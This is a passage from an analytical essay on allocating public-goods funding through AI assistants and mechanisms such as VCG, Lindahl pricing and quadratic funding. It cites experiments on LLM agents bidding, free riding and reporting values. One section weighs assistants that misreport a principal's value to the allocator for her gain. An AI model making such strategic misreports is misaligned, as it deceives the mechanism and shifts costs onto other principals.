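Allan Niemerg, who built a new voting app for the jury, analysed the trial data in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. Jurors disagreed about which of two projects was more valuable 40% of the time. If there is a right answer and jurors err independently, that rate implies each juror is right only about 72% of the time. Jurors also exaggerated how much more valuable one project was than the other. The median factor they gave was 5, but the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a median of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix. After this answer was reconciled with the others, Solidity received about a quarter of all the funding, a result the app gave the juror no way to foresee.

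More effort doesn't seem to help much. In an early batch of comparisons, jurors spent a median of 2.8 minutes on each pair of major Ethereum projects, and those who took longer did not give systematically different answers. Agreement depended more on which projects were compared. Two jurors agreed 63% of the time on the major projects but 89% of the time on general software libraries, which range from vital to trivial, though the 89% figure is based on only 28 pairs.

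A competitor in both the contest and the market objects, in another text called *Deep Funding*, to asking jurors "how much better" one project is than another, because they use different scales and a few erratic jurors can sway the result. Asking only which project is better would avoid this. The operators kept asking "how much better" because they feared that simple choices would spread the money too evenly and reward teams for splitting one project into several. The competitor also warns that the formula for combining answers has a very large effect. In the pilot, the repository of proposals for improving Ethereum got 30% of the weight, which jurors found unreasonable.

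Niemerg found that other questions were harder than they looked. Jurors disliked naming the least valuable project, and finding two projects of similar value took more effort than comparing a random pair. They liked the app's short AI-written project descriptions, which made them more confident about software they barely knew.

Better tools did not produce many more judgements. After a public launch that Buterin shared, about 50 people logged in and roughly 20 finished. The best data came from sessions in which an organiser sat down with a maintainer. Niemerg concludes that the main obstacle is motivation, and he suggests paying a project only if someone connected with it has completed the evaluation. That would bring in jurors who know the software well, but they would also have a stake in the result. A committee of three, including one of the round's operators, decides which judgements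 count.

### Predicting the jury instead of the value

Asking maintainers to compare dependencies two at a time had largely failed, partly because the lists were full of irrelevant items. Niemerg used an AI agent to search the projects' code and cut 13,099 links to 5,314, for $10 to $15. He then had a language model compare the remaining dependencies and turned its answers into weights. Maintainers saw these weights already filled in and corrected the ones they disagreed with, typically four to seven. Several of them told him the AI had found the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case.

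The contestants could see the pre-filled weights too. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, reasoned that most jurors would change only a few numbers, so he treated the pre-filled weights as the strongest predictor of the jury's answers. Adjusting them with other public data reduced his error by only 12%. In another contestant's model, a dependency's rank on the pre-filled list accounted for 60% of the total importance of the 45 inputs. Both models learned from the jury's answers for only three projects, so the exact figures aren't reliable, but relying on the pre-filled weights makes sense for a contestant trying to win.

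It also shows how a model can predict a jury without measuring what anything is worth. Maintainers may have left a number alone because it was right or because changing it was a bother, and the contestant does equally well either way. The organisers could find out which by giving some maintainers a blank form. The same AI weights also supplied the market's opening prices, so agreement between the AI's first guess, the jury and the market may reflect a single opinion.

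The comparisons between major projects have a similar weakness. For these, the app showed jurors an AI recommendation based on weights by David Gasquez, a data scientist who had won an earlier Gitcoin prediction contest. Niemerg told the model to depart from those weights less than 10% of the time. He had first tried simulating individual jurors, but the simulated jurors tended to pick whichever project came first and to answer "5 times" regardless of the projects.

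These patterns weaken one argument for the market. Yeung and colleagues expect prices to come closer to the truth than the jury does, because traders who don't know how the jurors are biased can only bet on the projects' real value. But traders who have seen past answers, or the form itself, can predict some of the bias and profit from it. In the trial, one entry in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* fitted its weights to 374 jury comparisons and used no information about the projects.

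About a week before the GG24 dependency contest ended, the organisers published the jury's weights for the three projects that determined the public leaderboard. One contestant studied where his model had gone wrong and wrote the reasons into his prompts, along with target weights for some dependencies. His error on those three projects fell from 0.36 to 0.075. He still trusts his older model more for the other 80 projects. That model relies partly on how many files use each dependency, so it gave a high rating to a testing library that language models had rated low.

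The right weights are hard to determine. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one contestant tested whether the jury gave higher weights to projects that many others depend on. The correlation was −0.13, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 98 projects. The jurors favoured finished programs and technical specifications, which other software doesn't depend on in the usual sense. They may have been right, or they may have overlooked the less visible libraries that Deep Funding was supposed to help. The competitor who criticised the jury's questions notes that nobody has a procedure for checking the final weights. A real test would have to track later outcomes, such as whether fewer projects lose their maintainers the way Ingress NGINX did.

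The contest that Gasquez won raises the same problem. According to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, 11 models predicted how an earlier round would divide $1.5 million. The best had an error of 0.016, against about 0.04 for random guessing. The organisers suggest that a funder could fall back on such predictions if fake accounts distort a round. But the useful inputs included a project's number of past donors and its popularity online, so the fallback would favour projects that were already popular.

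### AI scores alongside donations

Another 2025 pilot used AI to correct for popularity when funding 50 environmental and community projects from a $96,000 pool (Bryant, Aiyeloja and the Regen Coordination Council, 2025, *AI ImpactQF + Regen Coordination Global GG23 Retrospective*). GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 read each project's application and impact reports and scored it from 1 to 10 on five criteria. At least three people then reviewed each project using the AI evaluations, and the average of their scores became its impact score. These impact scores determined how half of the matching money was divided. Gitcoin's default formula, connection-oriented cluster match (COCM), determined the other half. COCM is Gitcoin's version of connection-oriented quadratic funding (CO-QF), which gives less matching to support from closely linked donors.

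Several projects with few donors but high scores gained from the change, and some popular ones with low scores lost. The reviewers' approval is weak evidence that the models were right, because the reviewers had read the AI's verdict before giving their own. The process also saved less work than one might expect, because the organisers had to collect the data, run each project through both models and compile the scores by hand.

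The payments were fairly even. No project got as much as $4,000 and most got more than $1,000, and the organisers worried that they had under-rewarded the best ones. The rating scale may be part of the reason. If money is proportional to scores, a project rated 9 gets only 50% more than one rated 6. In Deep Funding, where jurors can answer "999 times", the top project gets about 100 times as much as the bottom one. The answer format given to people or models may therefore affect the distribution of money as much as the projects do.

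Nine participants in the main round gave feedback and rated the fairness of the outcome at 4.3 out of 5. The feedback, published with the *AI ImpactQF + Regen Coordination Global GG23 Retrospective*, includes a complaint that the evaluation favours people who can describe their work in technical, metrics-heavy language over those who do the most good locally. This is a serious problem for any allocator that judges projects by their own reports, since teams will learn to write for the model. Some participants also worried about council members who had projects in their own rounds.

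### Inferring votes that nobody cast

Deep Funding's jurors judge what a project is worth to Ethereum, and the pilot's reviewers judged its impact, but neither group was asked what each principal wants. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) tested whether language models could infer that. It used 24 participatory budgeting exercises, in which about 75 online participants voted on how to spend $400,000 or $500,000 on 10 or 20 local projects. Three open models chose projects based on the actual votes, plain-language descriptions of the votes, or only each voter's age, sex and education.

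| What the model received | Average benefit, relative to a simple algorithm that used the votes | Valid answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual votes | 67% | 80% |
| No votes, only personal details | 68% | 72% |
| Votes described in words | 70% | 75% |

Damle and Faltings consider it promising that the models did as well without the votes as with them. But the models may have used the votes badly, since the simple algorithm only needs to rank projects by votes per dollar. Many answers were invalid because they exceeded the budget or didn't follow the required format. One model wrote that its five projects cost more than $800,000 and that it had cut the list to three to fit the $500,000 budget, but then returned all five. The models were from 2024, and an allocator today could leave the arithmetic to ordinary software.

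Inferring preferences is the harder part. Damle and Faltings compared the projects the models expected to be popular with those that actually were. With the best type of prompt, the overlap was 31% to 47% for the top quarter of projects and about 60% for the top half, where chance alone would give 25% and 50%. For the top three quarters, the overlap was 61% to 73%, no better than the 75% expected by chance. The models therefore had some idea of which projects were most popular, but little beyond that.

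A model that uses only age, sex and education will also give Ana and Chloe the same a if both are 40-year-old graduates. A personal assistant would have much more information about its principal, but the principal could influence what it learns.

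## Will principals and their assistants report honestly?

How much Ana gains by distorting what the allocator hears about her depends on the rule. Suppose that under Lindahl pricing the allocator asks each principal for her a and works out the funding and the prices from the answers. If Ana reports r while Ben and Chloe are honest, the project gets (r + 5)² dollars. She pays r(r + 5) of that for a benefit of 10(r + 5), so her net benefit is

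(10 − r)(r + 5)

Ana's net benefit is 50 dollars if she reports her true 5, and it peaks at 56.25 dollars if she reports 2.5. Her lower report reduces funding from 100 dollars to 56.25 dollars. Ben loses 7.50 dollars and Chloe loses 5 dollars, and their combined loss is twice Ana's gain.

If Ben and Chloe also choose the reports that are best for themselves, the three settle on reports of 4.67 for Ana, 0.67 for Ben and zero for Chloe. The project gets about 28 dollars and the group nets 78, barely more than the 75 it got from voluntary giving. Ana's report is nearly honest only because the others pay so little.

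Charging everyone the same share doesn't help, because Ana then wants to exaggerate. If the allocator believed the reports and split the bill three ways, she would claim 10 to raise funding to 225 dollars, the amount she prefers when she pays a third. Ben and Chloe would respond by claiming zero, and she would raise her claim to 15.

| Rule | Ana's best move if the others are honest | Her gain from lying | Funding if all three pursue their own interest |
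| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lindahl pricing | Report 2.5 | 6.25 | 28 |
| Equal shares, no pivotal tax | Report 10 | 8.33 | 225 |
| VCG | Report 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Majority vote, equal shares | Ask for 225, her true wish | 0 | 81 |
| Quadratic funding | Give 25 | No report to falsify | 100 |

Under VCG and the vote, a principal acting alone does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. In VCG, the pivotal tax ensures this. In the vote, the result doesn't depend on how far Ana's request is from the middle one, so she changes nothing by asking for 1,000 dollars instead of 225. Under quadratic funding, principals give money instead of reporting, but outside this example a principal's best gift depends on what the others give.

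An allocator that divides a pot also tempts principals to misreport their benefits. In the example of the ten principals who share 100 dollars, the Nash rule puts everything into project C because each of them gets 70 cents of benefit per dollar from it. If one supporter of A claims that C is worthless to her, the rule moves about 28 dollars from C to A, because it maximizes the product of everyone's reported benefits and so can't leave hers at zero. Her true benefit rises from 70 dollars to 78, while the benefit to each supporter of B falls from 70 dollars to 51.

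### What people did in the laboratory

VCG's guarantee matters little if people don't act on it. Experimenters have mostly tested the version for yes-or-no projects, which economists call the pivotal mechanism. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) gave subjects positive or negative values for a project and explained the rule to them. The subjects were far less honest than the experimenters had expected, and the experimenters couldn't explain why. *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) reports that only about 10% of the bids in this experiment were honest, and that 13 of the 20 subjects never reported their true value.

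Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suspected that subjects didn't understand the payoffs well enough to see that honesty was best. When they handed out detailed payoff tables along with the rule, the share of honest bids rose from 16% to 47%.

Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, gave subjects no explanation of the rule, only a table of payoffs. Subjects played in pairs. The project cost 20 units and was worth 9 to one player and 13 to the other, and both knew this. The low-value players chose an honest report, or one exactly as good, 74% of the time, and the high-value players 82%. So honesty under essentially the same rule has ranged from about 10% to about 80% across experiments. The experiments also differed in group size and in what subjects knew about one another, but how the rule is presented matters a great deal.

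Dishonest reports did less damage than these percentages suggest. Pairs in Homma and colleagues' experiment went ahead with the worthwhile project in at least 370 of 400 decisions. Other subjects, who used an assurance contract instead, went ahead in 316 of 400. The contract still left people better off on average, because the pivotal taxes went to nobody.

Healy ran the broadest comparison. Groups of five Caltech students played under one of five rules for 50 rounds, with four groups per rule. The project could be any size, each student knew only her own preferences, and an on-screen calculator showed the outcome of any combination of reports. Under VCG, 54% of reports were exactly honest, rising to 59% in the last ten rounds. Half the students were honest in at least nine of those ten rounds, while three were not honest in any of the 50 rounds. VCG was still the most efficient of the five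 rules.

Healy also tested a rule that the economist Mark Walker designed to repair Lindahl pricing. Everyone names a number, and the sum determines the size of the project. Each person's price depends on her two neighbours' numbers, not her own, so she can't lower it by understating her interest. If everyone plays the equilibrium, the group reaches the Lindahl outcome. But Healy's groups never settled there, and students often ended up with less than they started with, because the rule makes people overreact. If all five members respond to the previous round, a shared error changes direction and grows fourfold each time. If assistants revised their numbers every second, the error would probably just grow faster, unless their developers made them adjust more cautiously.

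### Why people misreport when honesty is best

Mori and Kawagoe point out that honesty is only weakly optimal under the pivotal mechanism, because in any particular situation some lies do equally well. In Tideman and Tullock's example, option A beats B by 70 dollars to 60, and a voter who would pay 40 dollars for A owes a tax of 30 dollars if she reports any amount above 30. She could report 31 or 4,000 dollars for years and see no sign of a mistake until another voter's wishes changed.

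Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom (2003) argue in *Secure Implementation Experiments* that almost all rules that reward honesty have this weakness. In their experiment, only half of the pairs played honestly under the pivotal mechanism. When the project could be any size and a single number described each player's preferences, 81% reported honestly. In that setting, every lie changes the funding and lowers the liar's payoff. Ana, Ben and Chloe are in this more favourable setting, since any report other than 5 costs Ana money under VCG.

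Healy's students had to report two numbers, and false ones could offset each other. Most false reports were close to combinations that would have cost the student nothing, given what the others had been reporting. The students behaved as if they were responding to the average of the others' reports over the last five rounds rather than reasoning from the rule. That explains why experience didn't make everyone honest.

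People also make errors that do cost them money. In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, many people bid more than the item is worth to them. To see why that is a mistake, a bidder has to separate her chance of winning from the price she will pay, for every bid the others might make.

### Does the assistant know what its principal wants?

A competent assistant should be able to read the rule, work through the payoffs and submit its principal's value, so an allocator running VCG might get from assistants the honest reports it can't get from people. This assumes that the assistant knows its principal's value and reports it unchanged, and that the principal has no reason to mislead the assistant.

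In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) review attempts to imitate individual people with language models. They report that the models imitate average people well, but that the models' answers vary less than real opinions do, tend towards the middle, and are often wrong for some racial and income groups.

The effect of such a drift depends on the rule. Suppose each assistant reports a value halfway between its principal's true a and the group's average of 3.33. Ana's reported a becomes 4.17, Ben's 3.17 and Chloe's 2.67. The total is still 10, so the project still gets the efficient 100 dollars. But under Lindahl pricing Chloe's bill rises from 20 dollars to 26.67, and Ana's falls from 50 to 41.67. An allocator that checked only total funding would not detect that those who care least were subsidising those who care most.

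There may be no single value for the assistant to know. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that VCG's guarantee can fail for language-model agents because it assumes that each participant has one fixed valuation, while a model's valuation can change with the wording of its prompt. If an assistant puts Ana's a at 5 when the project is called flood protection and at 4 when it is called a concrete wall, whoever writes the project description has some control over the result. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that merely swapping the order of two options lowered one small model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points, although the rules and payoffs stayed the same.

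### Does it report what it knows?

The evidence on simple auctions is encouraging. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave language models a value between 0 and 49 dollars and had them bid against two others in a second-price auction. In one version they submitted sealed bids, and in the other the price rose in steps and they only had to choose at each one whether to stay in.

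| Model | Average bid minus true value, sealed bids | The same with a rising price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose older models that still made mistakes, and they report that more capable ones were already close to honest. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, found that GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly what the item was worth to it. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and also found them close to honest bidding in this kind of auction. So when the rules are simple, models' inability to bid honestly is no longer much of a concern.

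An allocator can also help weaker assistants by explaining the rule well. Zhu and colleagues ran a second test in which models acting as students ranked schools under a rule that rewards honest rankings. Briefly telling the models that a rejected application moves on to the next choice cut the average error in their rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking them to think about their opponents' beliefs made their play worse overall. In the auctions, the changes that improved the models' bids didn't improve their explanations of their plans as much, so an operator should judge an assistant by its reports rather than its explanations.

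Hoshino and colleagues compared several rules for matching people with jobs or school places. Language models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects did in comparable tests. But rules that guarantee honesty is the best strategy didn't always produce more truthful reports from the models than rules without that guarantee. This suggests that models are honest partly out of a general disposition, and not because they have worked out that honesty benefits them. Such a disposition would be valuable under Lindahl pricing, where participants can gain by misreporting their preferences.

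It is hard to tell how honest agents remain when honesty costs their principals money. In a transcript from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), two agents divide tokens in proportion to the values they state, with no penalty for lying. The first agent's true value is 1 and the second's is 80. The first proposes that both state 1, and the second declines because "that would be dishonest for me". The first then proposes that both state 10. Honesty also benefits the second agent here, since honest statements would give it almost 99% of the tokens and matching ones only half.

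A cleaner test has to separate what an agent believes from what it reports. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this by recording each agent's belief before the agent learns how its report will affect its payoff. An operator could similarly record the value each personal assistant assigns to a project before it learns the payoff rule, then compare that with the value it later submits.

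### Do reasoning models free ride?

When a rule depends on contributions, a model's willingness to share costs matters more than its ability to calculate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent got 20 tokens and could put some into a common pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Agents could also join an institution whose members rewarded or punished one another. The prompts gave the agents no goal.

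Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people did in the human experiment this one was based on. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of cases. The four conventional models never gave that little.

More reasoning doesn't always reduce giving, though. In the same experiment, o3-mini gave 9.3 tokens on its lowest reasoning setting and 12.6 on its highest. In Affonso's results, the company behind a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size or reasoning ability did. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Cooperation also changed between models from the same company, falling from 50% to 1.5% across OpenAI's small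 models and rising from 8% to 57% across successive Google models. A principal whose assistant gets an upgrade may therefore start free riding without having decided to.

A high contribution rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement either. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can contribute the same amount even when the public good returns nothing, and that they can act against their own correct beliefs. An assistant that contributes out of habit would fund a useless project as readily as a good one.

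Memory and instructions also change what a model does. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B agents earned a reward of 1.43 in a public goods game when they remembered one past round but only 1.04 when they remembered 80. Reasoning made little difference to the decline. Personal assistants are likely to have long memories.

Bin Tareaf had complete results for 11 small models that played ten rounds of a public goods game. Only one reduced its contributions over time, as people usually do, and seven increased theirs. But when he told models to be self-interested in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two that had always cooperated stopped cooperating entirely. Asking one of them to reason step by step had nearly the same effect. The models in all these experiments are small or no longer the newest, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that an instruction can reverse a model's behavior.

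### Loyalty to one principal or fairness to all

If instructions have this much influence, someone has to decide what to put in them. The choice matters little under VCG, because the report that is best for Ana is also the one the group needs. Under Lindahl pricing, an assistant loyal to Ana reports 2.5 when the others are honest, while one that is fair to the group reports 5.

Honest reporting costs the most for the principals who value the project least. Suppose Ana's and Ben's assistants report strategically while Chloe's tells the truth. Ana's then reports 4 and Ben's reports zero, and the project gets 36 dollars. Chloe pays 12 dollars and nets 12. If her assistant had been strategic too, she would have paid nothing and netted about 21. If Ana's assistant were the only honest one, it would cost her less than a dollar, because she ends up paying for most of the project anyway.

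So it would be hard to defend asking assistants to be honest under Lindahl pricing unless the allocator can verify that all of them are. Chloe could reasonably complain that her assistant had given 9 dollars of her money to people whose assistants were willing to lie, and she could switch to one that would lie for her. A developer can avoid this conflict by never letting its assistant state false values under any rule, so that everybody at least knows what to expect. But principals would then have a reason to misstate their values to the assistant.

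### Lying to one's own assistant

Suppose Ana's assistant always reports exactly what it believes about her. Under Lindahl pricing, she then does best by convincing it that her a is 2.5. If the assistant is willing to misreport for her, she does best by telling it the truth and letting it find the most profitable lie to tell the allocator, as Dube's condition for honest delegation implies. The project gets $56.25 in both cases, because making the assistant more honest doesn't remove the pricing rule's reward for lying.

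VCG removes both temptations, provided that the assistant passes on what it learns. An assistant that shifts its reports towards the average brings one of them back, as did the assistant that multiplied every value by 0.75. Ana again has to overstate her interest for her assistant to report it correctly, while Chloe has to understate hers, claiming 0.67 so that her assistant reports 2. Developers who notice these extreme claims may correct for them more strongly, which gives principals a reason to exaggerate more.

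Delegation may also make people feel less guilty about lying. Affonso cites evidence that people who delegate to AI behave less honestly. Someone who would hesitate to write a false figure on a form can tell her assistant that she wants a good deal and let it choose the figure.

Misleading an assistant that has watched its principal for years is harder than writing a false number on a form. If the assistant infers how much Ana values a park from how often she goes there, she has to change her behaviour to mislead it. She might still do so. Under Lindahl pricing, she gains 6.25 dollars by convincing the assistant that her a is 2.5, so she would give up visits worth less than that to her. The group then loses the value of those visits as well as the funding, so this kind of lie is more wasteful than a false number on a form.

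The allocator could limit such behaviour by letting assistants use only what they learned before anyone proposed the project. This works best for a single unexpected decision. If the allocator funds projects every month, principals know that today's behaviour will affect next year's bills, so they have a reason to manage what the assistant sees from the start. The restriction would also exclude recent information about people whose needs have really changed, such as a new parent who has just started using the playground.

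## Who covers the deficit and who keeps the surplus?

The efficient level of funding in the running example is 100 dollars. To reach it, Ana, Ben and Chloe pay a total of 100 dollars under Lindahl pricing, 107 under VCG and 38 under quadratic funding, assuming they report honestly under the first two.

Lindahl prices are set to add up to the cost. VCG collects 7 dollars more than the cost, and this surplus comes from the pivotal taxes, which are there only to keep the reports honest. With equal shares, each tax in this example is 1.5 times the squared distance between a principal's a and the group's average, so the surplus grows with disagreement and is zero if everyone wants the same thing. Under quadratic funding, the matching pool has to cover the 62 dollars that contributions don't.

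### Why the surplus can't simply go back

Ana's refund must not depend on what she reports. If the allocator returned each principal's own tax, she would in effect pay no tax and would claim an a of 10, as she does when the three split the bill equally. Dividing the 7 dollars into three equal refunds gives her a weaker reason to exaggerate, because exaggerating raises the total taxes and a third of the increase comes back to her. If the others are honest, her best report is then 6.25 instead of 5, which raises funding to about 127 dollars and leaves her about a dollar better off.

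Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that VCG and its variants are the only efficient rules that make honesty best whatever the others do. In these variants, each principal also pays or receives an amount that depends only on the others' reports. In 1979 they proved that, when principals can have any quasi-linear preferences, no choice of these amounts balances the budget in every case. An efficient rule that makes honesty best in this strong sense will therefore sometimes run a deficit or a surplus.

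A footbridge shows why. It costs 120 dollars, and each of three residents values it at somewhere between 0 and 50 dollars and would pay 40 if the town built it. Consider only the cases in which everybody says either 0 or 50. The bridge is worth building only if all three say 50. Taxes arise only when exactly two say 50. Without the third resident those two would have built it and gained 10 dollars each, so the third owes 20. Now try to refund those 20 dollars, using a rule that treats the residents alike and looks only at what the other two said:

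- If nobody says 50, there is no tax money, so a resident who faces two 0s must get nothing.
- If one resident says 50, there is again no money. She faces two 0s and gets nothing, so the other two, who each face one 50 and one 0, must get nothing either.
- If all three say 50, there is still no money, so a resident who faces two 50s must get nothing.
- If two say 50, there are 20 dollars to return, but the earlier cases have already fixed everybody's refund at zero.

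Treating the residents differently wouldn't help, because if an unequal rule balanced the budget, averaging it over all the ways of swapping the residents would give a rule that treats them equally and also balances the budget.

This problem happens not to arise in the running example. If the allocator knows that all benefits have the form 2a√F, it can pay each principal half the squared difference between the other two's a. Ana gets 50 cents, Ben 4.50 dollars and Chloe 2 dollars, for a total of exactly 7 dollars. This works because the group's greatest net benefit is the square of the sum of the three a's. Multiplied out, that square has no term involving more than two principals, so the allocator can assign each term to a principal who has no influence on it.

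With only two principals there is nobody left over, and Laffont and Maskin (1980) prove in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* that balance is then impossible. With three or more, balance is possible for quadratic benefits, as these are when written in terms of √F, but not for the logarithmic benefits used earlier to test quadratic funding. Laffont and Maskin conjectured that the quadratic case is the only nontrivial exception, so a real allocator shouldn't count on balance.

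### Returning most of it

Martin Bailey and Ruggiero Cavallo separately found a refund that works whatever form the principals' benefits take. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) defines each of the n principals' refunds as 1/n of the smallest total tax that any report of hers could produce, given the others' reports. Given what Ben and Chloe report, the total would be smallest, at 75 cents, if Ana claimed 2.5, so she gets a third of that, 25 cents. Ben gets 2.25 dollars and Chloe gets 1 dollar. These refunds return half of the surplus, and the rest still leaves the group.

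The refund does much better in a single-item auction. If ten people value the item at 10, 20 and so on up to 100 dollars, the winner pays 90 dollars and the refunds return 88 of them. Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer later worked out the refunds with the best worst-case guarantee for auctions of several identical items. But the footbridge residents get nothing back, because each of them could always have brought the total tax down to zero. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Apt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) proves that, for yes-or-no projects with equal cost shares, no VCG variant can collect less than plain VCG in some cases without collecting more in others or sometimes running a deficit.

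A designer can still make that trade and aim for a good worst-case result. With three principals, the best such rule guarantees them two thirds of the greatest possible total, counting the money they save if the project doesn't go ahead. For larger groups, researchers use computer searches, such as the one in *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022), but they have exact answers only for up to five principals.

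Guo (2026) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* that the guarantee can approach 100% as the group grows, a question open since 2012. A perfect refund would use the total of all reports, including the recipient's own. Guo's rule replaces the recipient's report with an average over the other reports, then estimates the resulting error, the error in that estimate, and so on. Finally, it adds a small charge to rule out a deficit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the construction and a first proof.

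The result matters more in theory than in practice. By Guo's formula, the new rule guarantees nothing for groups of fewer than about 10,000 principals, and only about 26% of the best possible total for a group of a million. An older rule of his guarantees slightly more than half of that total for a group of any size.

Giving up a little efficiency may be better. Suppose the allocator ignores Ben's report, runs VCG for Ana and Chloe, and gives Ben their taxes. Funding rises from 100 dollars to 110.25, and the group's net benefit is 99.75, compared with 93 under VCG if the taxes are lost. Ben can't influence the amount he receives, so nobody has a reason to lie. But the allocator must choose whom to ignore before it sees the reports. If it draws lots among the three, the average loss is 3.50 dollars, the same as with the Bailey–Cavallo refund.

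Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, call the ignored person a sink. They prove that if people's values can be anything within a range, every balanced and honest rule that doesn't use lotteries or favour particular options in advance must have a sink. In the best such rule, the worst-case loss per person shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people. On real data from two applications, a version that picks the sink at random lost 5 to 100 times less than the worst case. For a large group, I expect the main objection to be political, because one person must lose her say and receive everyone else's taxes.

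### Honesty only in equilibrium

The budget can balance without ignoring anybody if the designer accepts a weaker guarantee that principals will report honestly. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published one such rule in 1979, as did Kenneth Arrow. It pays each principal the average benefit her report brings the others, and the others fund the payment. The allocator calculates that average from the known probabilities of the others' values, not their actual reports, so the payment depends only on her own report and the others can't change it through theirs.

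Suppose each footbridge resident is equally likely to value the bridge at 50 dollars or at nothing. If one resident says 50, there is a one in four chance that the other two also do, and then those two gain 20 dollars between them. Her report is therefore worth 5 dollars to them on average, so each of them pays her 2.50. A resident who says 0 receives nothing. When exactly two say 50, the third pays 5 dollars in total, the other two each end up 2.50 ahead, and no money is left over.

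The rule works only if everyone, including the allocator, knows the odds, as Nath and Sandholm point out. If the chance that a resident values the bridge is actually one in four, someone who doesn't care about it gains 2.50 dollars on average by claiming 50, because she collects her 5 dollars and rarely has to help pay for a bridge. An allocator with years of data might estimate the odds well, but the principals would have to believe its estimates. The rule also fails the participation constraint, since the third resident pays 5 dollars even though nobody builds anything.

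Theodore Groves and John Ledyard's rule of 1977 doesn't need the odds. Each principal names an amount, and the project gets the sum, F. With three principals and one possible choice of penalty, each pays

F/3 + d²/300 − e²/400

Here d is the distance between her number and the average of the other two, and e is the distance between those two. The penalties and rebates always cancel, so the payments add up to F whatever numbers people name. In equilibrium, Ana names 50, Ben 30 and Chloe 20. The project gets 100 dollars, the efficient amount, of which Ana pays 35.17, Ben 31.17 and Chloe 33.67.

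Laffont and Maskin (1982) note in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation* that the outcome is efficient only in Nash equilibrium. She would do best to name about 65 if Ben and Chloe each named 60, so her assistant has to predict what theirs will do. Participation is again a problem, because Chloe would end up about $11.50 worse off than with no project if her *a* were 1.

### Stretching a matching pool

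Quadratic funding has the opposite problem, because the sponsor's bill grows roughly with the square of the number of donors. Buterin and colleagues suggest blending the formula with plain donations. The sponsor picks a fraction α, and a project receives α times its quadratic amount plus (1 − α) times the sum of its gifts, so the sponsor pays only a fraction α of the full match.

Donors respond by giving less. With α at one half, Ana, Ben and Chloe give about 21.50, 5.20 and 1.90 dollars, the sponsor adds 20, and the project gets about 49 dollars instead of 100. In a large group, donors stop giving when another dollar would still bring 1/α dollars of total benefit.

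Matches paid at a fraction fixed in advance can still exceed the pool if more people give than the sponsor expected. Gitcoin therefore calculates every project's full match at the end of a round and scales them all down to fit the pool (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025, *Fair Decisions through Plurality*). If the full matches add up to k times the pool, each project gets its match divided by k. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) shows that this is the blend with α = 1/k, except that k depends on everybody's gifts. Most rounds also cap the share of the pool that any one project can take.

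That dependence makes projects compete. Suppose the pool holds 62 dollars, just enough to match the gifts of 25, 9 and 4 in full. Ten donors then give 1 dollar each to a second project, whose full match is 90 dollars. The full matches now add up to 152 dollars, so k is about 2.45 and the first project's match falls from 62 dollars to 25.30. If ten more people give the second project 1 dollar each, its full match rises to 380 dollars, and the first project's match falls to 8.70. Those ten dollars have moved 16.60 dollars from one project to the other without adding anything to the pool. The original efficiency proof does not account for this loss, because it assumes that a gift to one project does not reduce the others' matches.

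Buterin and colleagues argued that the blend would still divide a limited pool about as well as possible, because it underfunds every project by roughly the same factor. Pasquini shows that the factor can differ widely between projects. The table applies his formula to projects with equal donors who know k and adjust their gifts to it. Each entry is the total benefit, in dollars, of another dollar of funding.

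| Donors to the project | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 6.90 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 16.81 |

An efficient division would make the entries in each column equal. At k = 2 they are nearly equal for the two larger projects, so the original argument holds up reasonably well. At k = 20, moving a dollar from the project with one donor to the one with a hundred would raise total benefit by almost $16. The projects with the broadest support end up furthest below their efficient level, even though the rule was designed to reward broad support.

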